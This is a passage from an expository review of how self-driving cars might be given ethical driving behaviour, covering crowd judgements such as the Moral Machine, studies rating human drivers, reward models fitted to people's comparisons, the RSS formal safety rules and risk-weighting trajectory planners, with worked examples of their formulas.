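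Self-interest can also separate what people say is right from what they choose. *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* cites a study in which people approved of cars that endanger fewer lives, even at their occupants' expense, but preferred to buy cars that protect occupants. It also cites a suggestion that this conflict may disappear if people consider the crash from both the passenger's and the pedestrian's position. A rating task could easily include both perspectives.

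### Votes and rights in the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine, a website from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collected about 40 million judgements on forced choices shown as simple drawings. As Sütfeld and colleagues summarise the results, people most strongly preferred to save humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones and younger people over older ones. They also favoured women, people who were obeying the law, the physically fit and people of higher social status.

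Noothigattu and colleagues (2018), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 1.3 million people's answers to moral dilemmas to build a system that could decide new ones. They estimated how much weight each person gave to features such as the number of people at risk and their ages, then averaged the weights across everyone who answered. The system uses these averages to score each option in a new dilemma and picks the one with the highest score.

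Averaging voters' weights can give a different result from a majority vote. Suppose 60 voters lean slightly towards an option, with a weight of 1, and 40 lean strongly against it, with a weight of −2. The average is −0.2, so the minority wins. A large weight doesn't necessarily mean a strong feeling, because comparisons mainly measure how consistently someone chooses. A voter who applies one rule every time can therefore count for more than one who considers each case.

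The preference for people of higher status raises a more serious objection. Everyone has a right to equal protection, which should not depend on majority support. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving rules out choosing victims by personal features such as age or gender, both of which influenced participants' choices in Osnabrück and on the Moral Machine. Sütfeld and colleagues' best reply is that developers can remove such features from the model.

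Giving every person the same value is straightforward when a model has a separate number for each feature. In the 2017 study, this change reduced the accuracy of the four-second predictions by less than half a percentage point. In the 2019 studies, which included many more choices between two people, it would override a very strong preference for saving children. Anyone who accepts equal protection as a right should accept that result.

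If developers try to keep a car from considering age by deleting it from the data before fitting the model, a proxy such as walking speed may take its place. It is safer to fit the model with age included and then ignore the weight on age when the car makes decisions. A neural network trained on video has no single weight for age, so removing age's influence is much harder.

A car should still take age into account. A careful driver slows down near a small child because the child might run into the road, and can do so without thinking that the child's life is worth more. Developers would need to keep age in the part of the system that predicts what people will do and exclude it from any ranking of whom to protect.

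### Judging a driver at a yellow light

Researchers at North Carolina State University study less dramatic situations, using the Agent-Deed-Consequence (ADC) model. According to this model, people judge an act by the person's character and intentions, whether the act follows the rules, and how it turns out. These criteria correspond roughly to virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism, respectively.

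*Morality on the road* (2025) tested the model on 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy. In one story, a parent driving a child to school reaches a yellow light. Its eight versions vary whether the parent is caring or abusive, whether the parent stops or speeds up, and whether the child arrives on time or misses school because of a minor collision. In a second story, also with eight versions, a man taking his mother's cat to the vet comes to a stop sign. Each philosopher read one version of each story and rated the driver's conduct from 1 (not at all acceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable).

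All the parts of the model affected the ratings. Following the rule explained about 10% of the variation, good character 5% and a good outcome 4%. But the effect of following the rule depended on the parent's character. It raised a caring parent's rating from 4.6 to 7.8, and an abusive parent's only from 2.9 to 4.7. The evidence comes mostly from the story about the yellow light, where a full statistical model explained 49% of the variation in ratings, compared with only about 8% in the story about the cat.

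*Goodness behind a wheel* (2026) repeated the test with ethicists who had submitted work to a bioethics journal. The team kept 457 of 796 responses after removing incomplete surveys, suspected bots and people who gave nearly the same answer throughout. About half the ethicists read the stories and half watched animated versions. The researchers also showed 146 students clips on a 360-degree screen, including new situations such as a driver having to make way for an ambulance on a narrow mountain road.

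The table gives the average change in rating on the 10-point scale. The figure for character in the first row is calculated from the study's test statistics.

| Participants and format | Good character instead of bad | Rule followed instead of broken | Good outcome instead of bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers, text (2025) | about +2.1 | +2.7 | +1.1 |
| Ethicists, text (2026) | +1.1 | −1.4 | +2.0 |
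| Ethicists, video (2026) | +3.7 | +1.7 | +0.1 |
| Students, immersive video (2026) | +3.3 | +0.9 | +0.7 |

The students' row shows what they personally found acceptable, and their ratings of what society would accept followed the same pattern. The effect of character was large among both ethicists (1.21 standard deviations, with both formats combined) and students (1.16). Among students, the effects of rules and outcomes were much smaller, at about 0.3 each.

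Rule-following matters most for a driving policy, because the policy controls whether the car stops at a light but not the character of its passenger. Answers about rule-following were also the least stable. Ethicists who read the stories rated breaking the rule as more acceptable than following it, while those who watched the videos rated breaking it as less acceptable. The philosophers in 2025 had read nearly the same text as the first group and strongly favoured following the rule. The researchers say they have no compelling explanation, though they suggest that some readers saw the offences as minor breaches of convention. A car trained on the ethicists' ratings might therefore learn either to speed up or to stop at a yellow light, depending on whether the ethicists had read the stories or watched the videos.

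The strong effect of character is hard to apply to cars. The stories showed extreme behaviour, such as abusing a child or attacking a stray dog, which may have distracted participants from the driving. The researchers suggest that a car could show good character by accelerating gently and being courteous at junctions, but neither study tested this.

The ratings also depend partly on luck. A driver who speeds through a yellow light gets a lower rating if a collision follows, even though the decision was the same. A car must act before it knows the outcome, so a developer training on such ratings should stop each clip before the outcome.

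### How far philosophers and the public agree

The ethicists and the students both gave much higher ratings to drivers of good character and rated rule-following higher when they watched videos. The researchers did not compare the two groups statistically, and the scenarios, screens and study designs differed, so it is hard to conclude more than that the groups responded in generally similar ways.

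There is better evidence that ethicists with different theories judge driving similarly. Neither study found that people who favoured virtue ethics, deontology or consequentialism weighted the parts of the model differently. The 2025 study could easily have missed such a difference because only 37 of its philosophers favoured deontology, but the 2026 study included more than 140 ethicists who favoured each theory. Similar averages can still hide individual disagreement, and in the 2025 study philosophers varied more within each theoretical group than between groups.

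Both studies asked about human drivers, and people seem to judge machines more harshly. *Humans, machines, and double standards?* (Mayer, Buchner and Bell, 2023) described unavoidable crashes in which either the person in the vehicle or one or more pedestrians had to die. Participants rated the choice from 1 (very reprehensible) to 6 (very justifiable). In the first experiment, with 360 people, a human driver's choices averaged 3.64 and an autonomous vehicle's 3.18. In the second, with 755 people, the averages were 3.39 and 2.86. Calling the driving system "Alina" raised the vehicle's average to 3.11.

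This double standard may do only limited damage to training. Participants preferred the vehicle to spare the pedestrians whether a human or a machine was driving, and the second experiment found no sign that the strength of this preference depended on the driver. If people rate everything a machine does lower by the same amount, the ranking of its options doesn't change. The bias would matter more if a developer required the car to reach a minimum rating. It could also matter in ordinary traffic, where people might excuse a human driver for creeping over a stop line but not a machine.

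### From comparisons to a reward

A reward model fitted to comparisons between pairs of clips avoids some of the problems with rating scales. Developers commonly base it on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each clip a score, r, and assumes that:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose a car stops for a waiting pedestrian in clip A and drives past in clip B, and 70% of raters prefer A. The best-fitting scores for the two clips differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The predicted preference depends only on this difference, so a bias against machines that lowers every score by the same amount has no effect.

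The Osnabrück value-of-life model has the same form, with obstacles in place of clips. The formula for inferring a reward from drivers' behaviour is also similar, but here the evidence is what raters say they prefer.

The model assumes that a single scale can describe everyone's preferences. If 70% of raters prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to a third clip, C, then A must score about 1.7 more than C, and the model predicts that 84% will prefer A to C. If the real figure is 60%, no set of scores can fit all three percentages.

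A neural network calculates the scores so that clips nobody has rated can also be scored. It scores each moment of a clip and adds the results. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' answers as probable as possible. A rater gives one answer for the whole clip, so the network must learn from many examples whether people objected to late braking, stopping too close or something else.

A policy trained to maximize the score will always stop in the example above, even though 30% of raters preferred the car to drive on. The model also cannot distinguish between most raters being unsure and raters being split into two firmly opposed groups, because either could produce the 70% figure.

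Combining groups can even cancel out their preferences. Suppose 80% of raters regularly drive and the other 20% mostly walk. If 40% of the drivers and 90% of the walkers prefer the car to stop, exactly half of all raters prefer stopping. The reward model then gives stopping and driving past equal scores, although neither group is evenly divided.

A developer can handle disagreement between groups of raters by recording which group each rater belongs to and fitting a separate reward model for each group. This makes the disagreement visible, but someone still has to decide how much weight each group gets. There is a good case for giving pedestrians extra weight, because they face most of the danger at a crossing and regular drivers may outnumber them among the raters.

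### What two raters taught the Ethical Decision Head

In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) used Bradley–Terry scores to train a policy for unavoidable crashes. They wrote 200 scenarios, 160 for training and 40 for testing, and described each with 40 numbers representing details such as the car's speed and the pedestrians in each possible path. The policy had to choose whether to keep going, swerve left or swerve right.

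The team scored the policy's answers against two ethical frameworks. The correct action was to hit the fewest pedestrians under the utilitarian framework, and always to keep going under the one they called Kantian. This is a loose reading of Kant, who objected to using people merely as a means. A car that swerves away from five people and hits one does not use that person to save the others, since it would have swerved the same way if that person had not been there.

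Two college students with no formal training in these theories chose the outcome they considered more ethical from each pair. A reward model's estimate of their preferences made up 70% of the policy's reward, and basic safety requirements made up the other 30%.

Under the Kantian framework, the correct answer was always to keep going. The policy learned to do this, but that shows only that the software worked. Under the utilitarian framework, the policy agreed with the correct answers in only 42.5% of test scenarios. Agreement peaked at 90.3% when the researchers removed the human feedback and trained the policy directly on a reward they had written.

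Mbrice and colleagues report that in about half the scenarios, the policy trained on feedback chose self-sacrifice over reducing casualties. They conclude that the raters rewarded apparent heroism and that the policy faithfully learned "human ethics as humans practice it".

Other details in the paper make this interpretation doubtful. The policy never swerved left, although that was the correct answer in 100 of the 200 scenarios, and a preference for self-sacrifice would not obviously make a car avoid one direction. Always swerving left would have scored 50% across the full set, better than the trained policy did on its test. The paper also defines the correct action by the number of pedestrians hit, so a car that sacrificed its passenger to spare pedestrians would often be scored as correct. According to one of the paper's captions, the reward model overfitted to noise in the raters' preferences,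 which is a simpler explanation than a preference for self-sacrifice.

Some people probably do approve of self-sacrifice beyond what the number of casualties would justify. When Mayer and colleagues asked about one person in the vehicle and one pedestrian, participants thought it more justifiable to sacrifice the person inside, although one person died either way. But Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that their two raters cannot establish this for people in general. They also kept no statistics on how consistently people had applied the rules behind the correct answers. The most useful lesson of their experiment may be that a policy can learn something neither its designers nor its raters intended when the reward comes from very few people.

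### Combining public judgement with expertise

*Goodness behind a wheel* describes a hybrid method that would consult policymakers, engineers and drivers as well as laypeople and ethicists. This method is the best available answer to the human-rights objection, provided the groups have different jobs. Experts and lawmakers could set limits that no vote can change, such as a ban on ranking people by social status. Laypeople's comparisons could then settle questions within those limits, for instance how long a car should wait for a pedestrian who hesitates at the kerb.

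However, experts cannot simply replace the public, because the ethicists' views on breaking traffic rules reversed when the format changed from text to video. Ordinary people's views also seem to depend on how researchers ask, since workshop participants and survey respondents differed in the study by Reed and colleagues.

A developer could test whether raters' preferences depend on how a manoeuvre is presented by showing them the same manoeuvre in words and on video, from the driver's seat and from the kerb. Preferences that stay the same across these versions are reasonable candidates for a reward. If the preferences change, collecting more ratings in a single format would only make the result look more certain than it is, and an explicit rule that people can inspect and challenge may be a better choice.

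## Writing careful driving as formal rules

The best-known set of explicit driving rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) starts from the duty of care, the legal principle that people should take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Human drivers use common sense to interpret that duty, and the paper tries to turn that common sense into formulas.

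The researchers wanted rules partly because testing takes so long. They estimate that human driving causes about one fatal accident per million hours, and they think the public will expect machines to be 1,000 times safer. Demonstrating that level of safety on the road would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and engineers would have to repeat the test whenever they changed the software.

### Five rules and a following distance

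In plain words, the rules are:

1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Right of way is given, not taken. A car with a green light must still brake for someone stuck in the junction if it has room to stop.
4. Be cautious where the view is blocked.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another one, you must.

The last rule lets a car break traffic law to avoid a crash, for instance by crossing a lane line, but not cause a milder crash instead. Mobileye explains that the car could misjudge which crash is milder, because there might be a baby in the back seat of the other vehicle.

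The first rule requires a minimum gap between a car and the one ahead:

gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + ρa)²/(2b) − u²/(2B), or zero if that is negative

Here v is the speed of the car behind and u the speed of the car in front. The response time, ρ, is how long the car behind takes to start braking, and a is the most it might accelerate during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b. B is the assumed maximum braking rate of the car in front.

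Suppose, for illustration, that a car at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) approaches a stationary one, with a response time of 1 second, acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 4 m/s². During the response time, the car travels almost 14 metres at its original speed, plus 1 metre because it may be accelerating. It then needs about 31.6 metres to stop, so the minimum gap is about 46 metres. Without the possible acceleration, it would be 38 metres.

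If the car in front is also doing 50 km/h and can brake at 8 m/s², it will travel about 12 metres before it stops, so the gap can shrink to about 34 metres. The harder the car in front might brake, the closer the gap must be to 46 metres.

The proof that this prevents rear-end crashes starts from the fact that two cars cannot collide until the gap between them has fallen below the minimum. When that happens, the car behind must start braking within its response time, and the formula guarantees enough room to stop. The car behind doesn't need to predict what the driver ahead intends, but the guarantee fails if that driver brakes harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm the result for movement along a lane.

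### A child behind a parked van

Around pedestrians, the car must first determine who has priority. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give priority to pedestrians on a typical residential street and to cars on a fast road with a pavement. At a crossing with traffic lights, priority depends on the signal. Even a car with priority must brake for a pedestrian who steps out far enough ahead.

A child may be standing out of sight in front of a van parked on a residential street. If a car had to assume that every hidden spot contained somebody who might be moving at any speed, it could never pass a parked van. The researchers therefore let the car ignore "unreasonable" situations, in which the hidden person moves faster than a limit set for that place, but require it to be ready for anyone slower.

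The rules cover a hidden child in one sentence, under which the car "can assume that the occluded pedestrian will not perform a cut-in". The child's remaining protection depends on the maximum speed assumed for the child.

A simplified calculation shows how much. Suppose the car's path is 2 metres from the side of the van. A child who emerges at speed w reaches that path after 2/w seconds. When the child appears, the car must be able either to stop in time or to get past before the child arrives. The hardest case is a child who appears just after the car has come too close to stop. At constant speed, the car covers its own stopping distance in ρ + v/(2b) seconds. This must be no more than 2/w, so the highest safe speed is:

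v = 2b(2/w − ρ)

The table uses a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 4 m/s², and leaves out any acceleration.

| Assumed speed of the child | Time to reach the car's path | Highest speed for the car |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s (slow walk) | 2.0 s | 43 km/h |
| 1.5 m/s (brisk walk) | 1.3 s | 24 km/h |
| 2 m/s (jog) | 1.0 s | 14 km/h |
| 2.8 m/s (run, 10 km/h) | 0.7 s | 6 km/h |
| 4 m/s or more (sprint or bicycle) | 0.5 s or less | None is low enough |

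If a child walks briskly instead of slowly, the car's permitted speed falls by almost half. A child moving at 4 m/s reaches the car's path before the car has begun to brake.

### Who decides what is reasonable

Like the philosopher Himmelreich, Mobileye points out that a car would have to drive very slowly to be able to stop for any child who might rush out. The company adds that no human drives that slowly past parked vehicles, because society accepts a "reasonable risk" so that people can get around. It wants regulators to define that risk.

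This brings human habit back into the rules, because what drivers do becomes evidence of what is reasonable. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* defines the minimum braking rate as the least that a human driver would be likely to use. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also appeal to habit when they discuss a highway driver who cannot see past the car ahead. To allow for a stopped vehicle hidden beyond that car, the driver would have to keep a gap of about 45 metres at 30 m/s (108 km/h). They reject this as too defensive because drivers commonly keep a much smaller gap. But 45 metres is only 1.5 seconds at that speed, and Mobileye describes a two-second gap as the safe distance taught to new drivers.

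Fitting the values to habit would also copy the risks that drivers take. Suppose drivers usually pass parked vans at 40 km/h. In the calculation above, that speed is justified only if a child is assumed to move no faster than about 1.1 m/s, which is slower than most adults walk. Any child who ran out would then count as moving unreasonably fast, and under RSS the car would not be responsible for hitting them, provided it braked properly once they appeared.

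Drivers' speeds do carry some useful information. People pass vans faster than the table allows partly because most vans have nobody behind them, and a worst-case rule doesn't account for the probability that a child is there. Drivers also tend to slow down outside schools. A regulator could similarly require cars to allow for hidden children running out near a school and hidden adults walking out elsewhere. Marking these areas on the map would capture some of a careful driver's sensitivity to place, although the regulator would still have to decide how many streets to slow down.

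Standards bodies have so far mainly specified which assumptions developers must consider. Standard 2846 from IEEE (2022), an international engineering association, sets out a minimum list of assumptions about how other road users can be expected to behave. A recommended practice, 3321 (IEEE, 2025), explains how to apply those assumptions and find suitable values or ranges for them. IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026) describes an amendment, 2846a, that covers more scenarios and types of road user. The amendment was available as an approved draft and was due for formal publication that summer. The group's eight voting members include Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia, but not Mobileye.

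These documents leave much unspecified. IEEE's working group excludes perception errors from the standard and warns that the standard does not guarantee the whole system's safety. A car could therefore be programmed with every required assumption about pedestrians and still fail to detect a pedestrian.

Mobileye still presents RSS as the safety model for its driving policy and lists a 2019 Chinese industry standard based on RSS. Mobileye (2026) also reports that TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, recommended Mobileye's safety management system in March 2026 after a year-long review under European rules. The review covered the company's processes and how it assigns responsibility for safety, so it is not evidence that any particular value in RSS is right.

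### When rules conflict

A car given several rules will sometimes be unable to obey all of them. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a method used at the self-driving company nuTonomy that ranks the rules by importance. Each rule scores every possible path by how badly the path breaks it, such as by the number of seconds spent above the speed limit. In a fully ranked rulebook, the car compares two paths on the most important rule first and moves down the list only if they tie.

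If an obstacle blocks the lane, for example, the car crosses a double line rather than hit it, because the rule against collisions ranks higher. In another test, the car had to pass a stationary vehicle. It crossed the lane boundary to leave more room when clearance ranked above lane-keeping, but stayed in its lane and passed closer when the order was reversed. If the obstacle were a cyclist, the same ranking would determine whether the car made the considerate exception discussed earlier.

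Strict ranking is easy to understand but can be too rigid. If clearance ranks first, the car would cross the line to gain one missing centimetre. Developers can instead give two rules the same rank and add their weighted scores, but then someone has to choose the weights.

The order of the rules can also favour the company over the people in the crash. Censi and colleagues simulated two vehicles appearing about 12 metres ahead of a car doing 9.5 m/s, one in each lane, too close for it to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the oncoming lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle at a lower speed. When collisions that were the car's own fault ranked as worse, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was travelling the wrong way. The example shows that ranking fault first can mean accepting a harder impact. The researchers' claim that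 an example like this "fully captures" RSS is too strong, since RSS also sets safe distances and rules for hidden road users. They argue that the public, not engineers, should settle priorities that concern safety and liability.

Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022), in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, took their rules from the British Highway Code instead. They analysed all 307 of its rules by hand and wrote 313 rules for a program that advises the car. The car sends the program its beliefs about the road and its intentions, and the program returns a list of actions, each labelled "must" or "should" as in the Code. For example, when a car has just left a patch of fog, the program advises that it must switch off its fog lights.

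The program does not check its advice for conflicts. The researchers suggest that a legal duty should normally take priority over a recommendation, and that the car can choose between two conflicting recommendations. The car needs some other way to make that choice, so the Code alone does not specify a complete driving policy.

### Lawful but inconsiderate

One objection to written rules is that they set a minimum and leave out courtesy. Collenette and colleagues illustrated this with two simulated cars. One obeyed all the advice it received. The other, which they called "morally bankrupt", obeyed only the legal duties and otherwise drove as fast as it could. Both stopped at red lights and overtook safely, but the second car stayed in the overtaking lane afterwards and turned right in front of oncoming traffic. The researchers considered its driving technically legal but would have failed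 it in a driving test.

Even that is doubtful, because the program's list of legal duties includes showing consideration for others. The researchers left consideration undefined because it is hard to measure, and the car did not take it into account. The "should" rules partly make up for this, for example with the advice to give way to people waiting at a zebra crossing.

RSS also leaves out other parts of careful driving. In one of the paper's examples, a pedestrian standing in a residential road needs a safety zone with a radius of only 50 cm. A car could comply by passing just outside that zone, with an added margin for its own steering, though most people would find this frightening. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as a duty to avoid aggressive driving combined with permission to drive assertively, and a car can comply with this without ever doing other road users a favour.

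The rule that right of way is given does not solve this problem. Intel (2019), Mobileye's parent company, describes careful driving as a social contract in which drivers give up the right of way "if others claim it". An old man who waits at the kerb for a clear road claims nothing, so the rule does not help him. Developers could add a rule requiring the car to yield to him, but they would have to do the same for every kind of courtesy they wanted, and the list could grow long. Censi and colleagues had about 15 rules in their working software but estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

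The main defence of written rules is that people can inspect and enforce them. For example, the RSS paper gives a distance of roughly 15 metres for a pedestrian running at 10 km/h, but its formula and stated values give only about 5 metres. Anyone with a calculator can find this apparent mistake and ask for a correction, whereas nobody could find a similar mistake by reading the weights of a network trained on video. A regulator can also change one value, such as the assumed speed of a hidden child, and work out how much every car would have to slow down.

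This is a strong reason to use rules for minimum safety standards, and developers don't have to write the rest of the driving policy by hand. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed RSS to work with any method of choosing actions, including reinforcement learning. A company could train a policy to be courteous, using people's ratings or recordings of considerate drivers, and let the rules override the policy when the car came too close to somebody. If the training failed to make the car courteous, the rules would still limit the harm.

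Enforcement still depends on what the car reports. Collenette and colleagues point out that an outside body could check whether a car followed the Highway Code without seeing the manufacturer's source code. But their program relies on truthful reports from the car about its situation, and they cite Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which cars behaved differently during tests, as a reason not to take that for granted. A car that failed to detect a pedestrian would also pass the check, because it would have reported an empty crossing. An inspector would therefore need independent evidence of who was at the crossing, such as video from a roadside camera.

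## Weighting the risk to pedestrians and cyclists

Formal rules determine which paths a car may take. They usually permit several, and some of these are much riskier for pedestrians and cyclists than others. Three research teams have built planners (driving policies that compare possible paths) that estimate this risk and try to reduce it.

### The Munich planner

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner from the Technical University of Munich. At each time step it generates many possible paths, estimates the risk to each road user on every path, and follows the one with the lowest cost. It defines risk as:

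risk = probability of a collision × harm if it happens

The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go and how uncertain each prediction is. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and reflects the chance of serious injury, which the team estimated from American crash records. It depends heavily on how much a crash changes a person's speed. When A and B collide, A's speed changes by:

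Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h. The planner therefore assigns nearly all the expected harm to the pedestrian, without a special weight for pedestrians. *ChauffeurNet*'s collision penalty, by contrast, gave a pedestrian much less weight than a car.

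The harm estimate leaves out property damage and personal characteristics such as age. Both choices fit the 2017 code of Germany's ethics commission, which puts human life above property and rules out choosing victims by such characteristics. The code also forbids offsetting one victim against another, although it allows general programming that reduces the number of injuries. Under the code, people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who are not involved. This rule seems to favour a pedestrian over a car's occupant, but the code does not specify how much extra risk the occupant should accept.

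### Four principles and two paths

Suppose a car can pass a pedestrian in two ways. Path A stays in the lane and passes close to the pedestrian. Path B leaves more room but moves the car towards oncoming traffic. The figures are invented and, for simplicity, leave out the people in the oncoming cars.

| | Risk to pedestrian | Risk to occupant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 2% × 0.9 = 0.018 | 2% × 0.05 = 0.001 | 0.019 |
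| Path B | 0.5% × 0.9 = 0.0045 | 4% × 0.4 = 0.016 | 0.0205 |

Minimising total risk selects path A, which leaves the pedestrian with 18 times the occupant's risk. Minimising the largest individual risk selects path B, where that risk is 0.016, compared with 0.018 on path A. Path B raises the total risk slightly but cuts the pedestrian's risk by three-quarters.

The Munich planner uses a weighted sum of four principles. The Bayes principle minimises the average risk, and the equality principle minimises the average difference between people's risks. The maximin principle, from the philosopher John Rawls, gives priority to whoever could end up worst off. The responsibility principle gives less weight to people who caused the danger.

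| Principle | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes (average risk) | 0.0095 | 0.01025 |
| Equality (difference in risk) | 0.017 | 0.0115 |
| Maximin (worst possible harm) | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The planner's maximin principle is based on harm, not probability, so it does not favour either path here. If all the principles have equal weight and nobody is responsible for the danger, path B has the lower cost because of the equality principle.

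Equal weights can also favour what philosophers call levelling down, which means making people more equal by harming someone and helping nobody. Suppose path C puts a risk of 0.018 on both people, with the same worst possible harm. It is no better than path A for the pedestrian and much worse for the occupant, yet its combined Bayes and equality cost is 0.018, compared with 0.0265 for path A and about 0.022 for path B.

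The planner's terms for comfort and progress might rule out path C in practice. A safer remedy is to keep the weight on equality below half the weight on average risk, because raising anyone's risk then never improves a path's score. In this example, an equality weight that is 14% of the weight on average risk is enough to select path B over path A. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their tests.

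The responsibility principle could weaken pedestrians' protection. It gives less weight to the risk to people who break traffic rules, partly to discourage pedestrians from relying on autonomous cars to stop when they step into the road. It also gives motorists a small share of responsibility for bringing a heavy, fast vehicle onto the road.

If the pedestrian in the example had broken a rule, the planner would switch back to path A once it discounted their risk by more than about 70%. This assumes that the planner averages the discount across everyone, as it does with risk. The printed formula omits this averaging, probably by mistake, and without it the formula could reward the planner for increasing a rule-breaker's risk in a busy scene.

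In a city like Austin, a planner that gave less weight to the risk to people who break traffic rules would do so more often for Black pedestrians and people who look unhoused, because they break crossing rules more often. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that the planner cannot determine whether someone ran into the road carelessly or was being chased.

The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk. It may choose a path above this limit only if no acceptable path exists, so it would stay behind a cyclist if overtaking were too dangerous. If the limit in the example were 0.017 per person, the planner would rule out path A regardless of the weights.

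### Results in 2,000 simulated scenarios

The Munich team ran the planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a collection of recorded and hand-made traffic situations. They compared it with a selfish planner that minimised only the car's own risk and with a standard planner that ignored risk. They looked at the 100 highest risks in each group of road users, because most other risks were close to zero.

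The ethical planner exposed other road users to less risk than the selfish planner did, while the car's own risk was similar under both. Risk fell most for vulnerable road users, although they still faced more risk than others because a collision would hurt them more.

Risk is a weak measure of success here because the researchers calculated it with the same kind of formula that the planner was designed to minimise. Harm in simulated crashes is a better measure, and it was similar for vulnerable road users under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy between the risk and harm results to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes.

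The other road users in the simulation did not react to the car, so the team left the responsibility principle out of the test. The planner also assigns risk only for collisions with the autonomous car, so it would not count a crash between two other drivers who swerved to avoid the car. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) proposes a planner that can switch between road users' perspectives when minimising risk.

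### Cognitive encoding in Hong Kong

Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) add ideas from neuroscience in *Empowering safer socially sensitive autonomous vehicles using human-plausible cognitive encoding*. According to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, the team wanted to reproduce the way a good driver at a junction protects pedestrians first, even if this makes nearby vehicles slightly less safe, and attends to the vehicles once the pedestrians are safe. Existing systems instead assess risk one pair of road users at a time.

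The Hong Kong system first assesses the risk involving each road user from their speed, distance and predictability. It then weights those risks by type of road user, giving vulnerable people priority. Finally, it combines the weighted risks into a "behavioral belief", which guides the car's decision and accounts for wider effects, such as whether a quick lane change would make other drivers brake.

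The last step draws most directly on theories of the brain. Southeast University's *Professor Zhu Meixin Published Significant Research Findings on Autonomous Driving* calls the method "SR active inference". Active inference is a theory that people perceive and act to reduce the mismatch between what they expect and what they sense. SR probably stands for successor representation, a term in the title of a related paper by the group on SUSTech's website. Some of the same researchers had already used an SR-based map to guide lane changes (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2023, *Human-like decision making for lane change based on the cognitive map*).

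A successor representation stores where each situation tends to lead. In its standard form, it gives a situation s the value:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′)

M is the expected number of future visits to situation s′, with sooner visits counting more, and R is how good or bad that situation is. Suppose moving off now leads, on average, to 0.1 close passes of a pedestrian and 0.3 of a truck. If every close pass carries a penalty of 1 point, the total expected penalty is 0.4. If the penalty for passing a pedestrian closely rises to 5 points and the penalty for a truck stays at 1, the total is 0.8. Changing this weight in R leaves the predictions in M the same.

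If the Hong Kong system works this way, it resembles human cognition mainly in M, while the priority it gives pedestrians comes from R. The researchers would then have drawn on theories of the brain for how the system combines information, but set its priorities themselves.

### Human likeness or chosen weights?

The Hong Kong team also used 2,000 CommonRoad scenarios, in which overall risk fell by 26.3% and risk to vulnerable road users fell by 22.9%. In accidents, protection improved by 51.7% for vulnerable road users, 17.6% for all road users and 8.3% for the car itself. HKUST's announcement describes the 8.3% as a reduction in the car's risk and the 51.7% as a cut in potential harm, but the paper's abstract describes both as gains in protection in accidents.

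Neither the abstract nor the announcement gives the baseline for these percentages. A 26.3% reduction would be impressive against the Munich planner but much less so against a planner that did not account for risk. HKUST also reports that cars finished their driving tasks 13.9% faster, so slower driving probably does not explain the gains.

Risk to vulnerable road users fell by less than overall risk, which is surprising because the system gives them priority. Extra weight on pedestrians should mainly help pedestrians, so this is some evidence that the weights do not explain the whole improvement. The improvement could also come simply from considering everyone's risk, which the Munich planner does without imitating human cognition.

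The team could separate these explanations by testing the planner with and without the cognitive encoding, each with equal and unequal weights. If the encoding still lowered risk with equal weights, the method of combining information would explain the reduction. If unequal weights worked just as well without the encoding, human likeness would add little.

Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, question whether a car needs to think like a person. They argue that machines manipulate symbols without understanding them and cannot make ethical decisions, so designers should limit the harm they cause. They compare a car to a coffee machine that serves young men but never old women. The machine has no opinion about either group, but its behaviour is still discriminatory, and its designers need to prevent that. On this view, the cognitive encoding is useful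 only if it makes the car safer.

Evans and colleagues think that cars in normal conditions can satisfy everybody's claim to safety, so ranking claims matters mainly in risky manoeuvres and unavoidable collisions. The Munich approach gives a better account of ordinary driving, because a car that passes a cyclist closely shifts risk onto the cyclist even if they don't collide.

### Learning from rare dangerous events

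Li and Okhrin used reinforcement learning to teach a policy to limit risk. Their system, EthicAR, tries to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its expected total ethical cost below a limit, η:

maximise expected reward, subject to expected ethical cost ≤ η

During training, the penalty for risk rises when the cost exceeds the limit and falls when the cost is below it. The ethical cost combines three of the Munich principles (Bayes, equality and maximin) and uses the same formula for harm. It gives vulnerable road users no extra weight, although the separate driving reward deducts 15 points for hitting one and 10 for hitting a vehicle.

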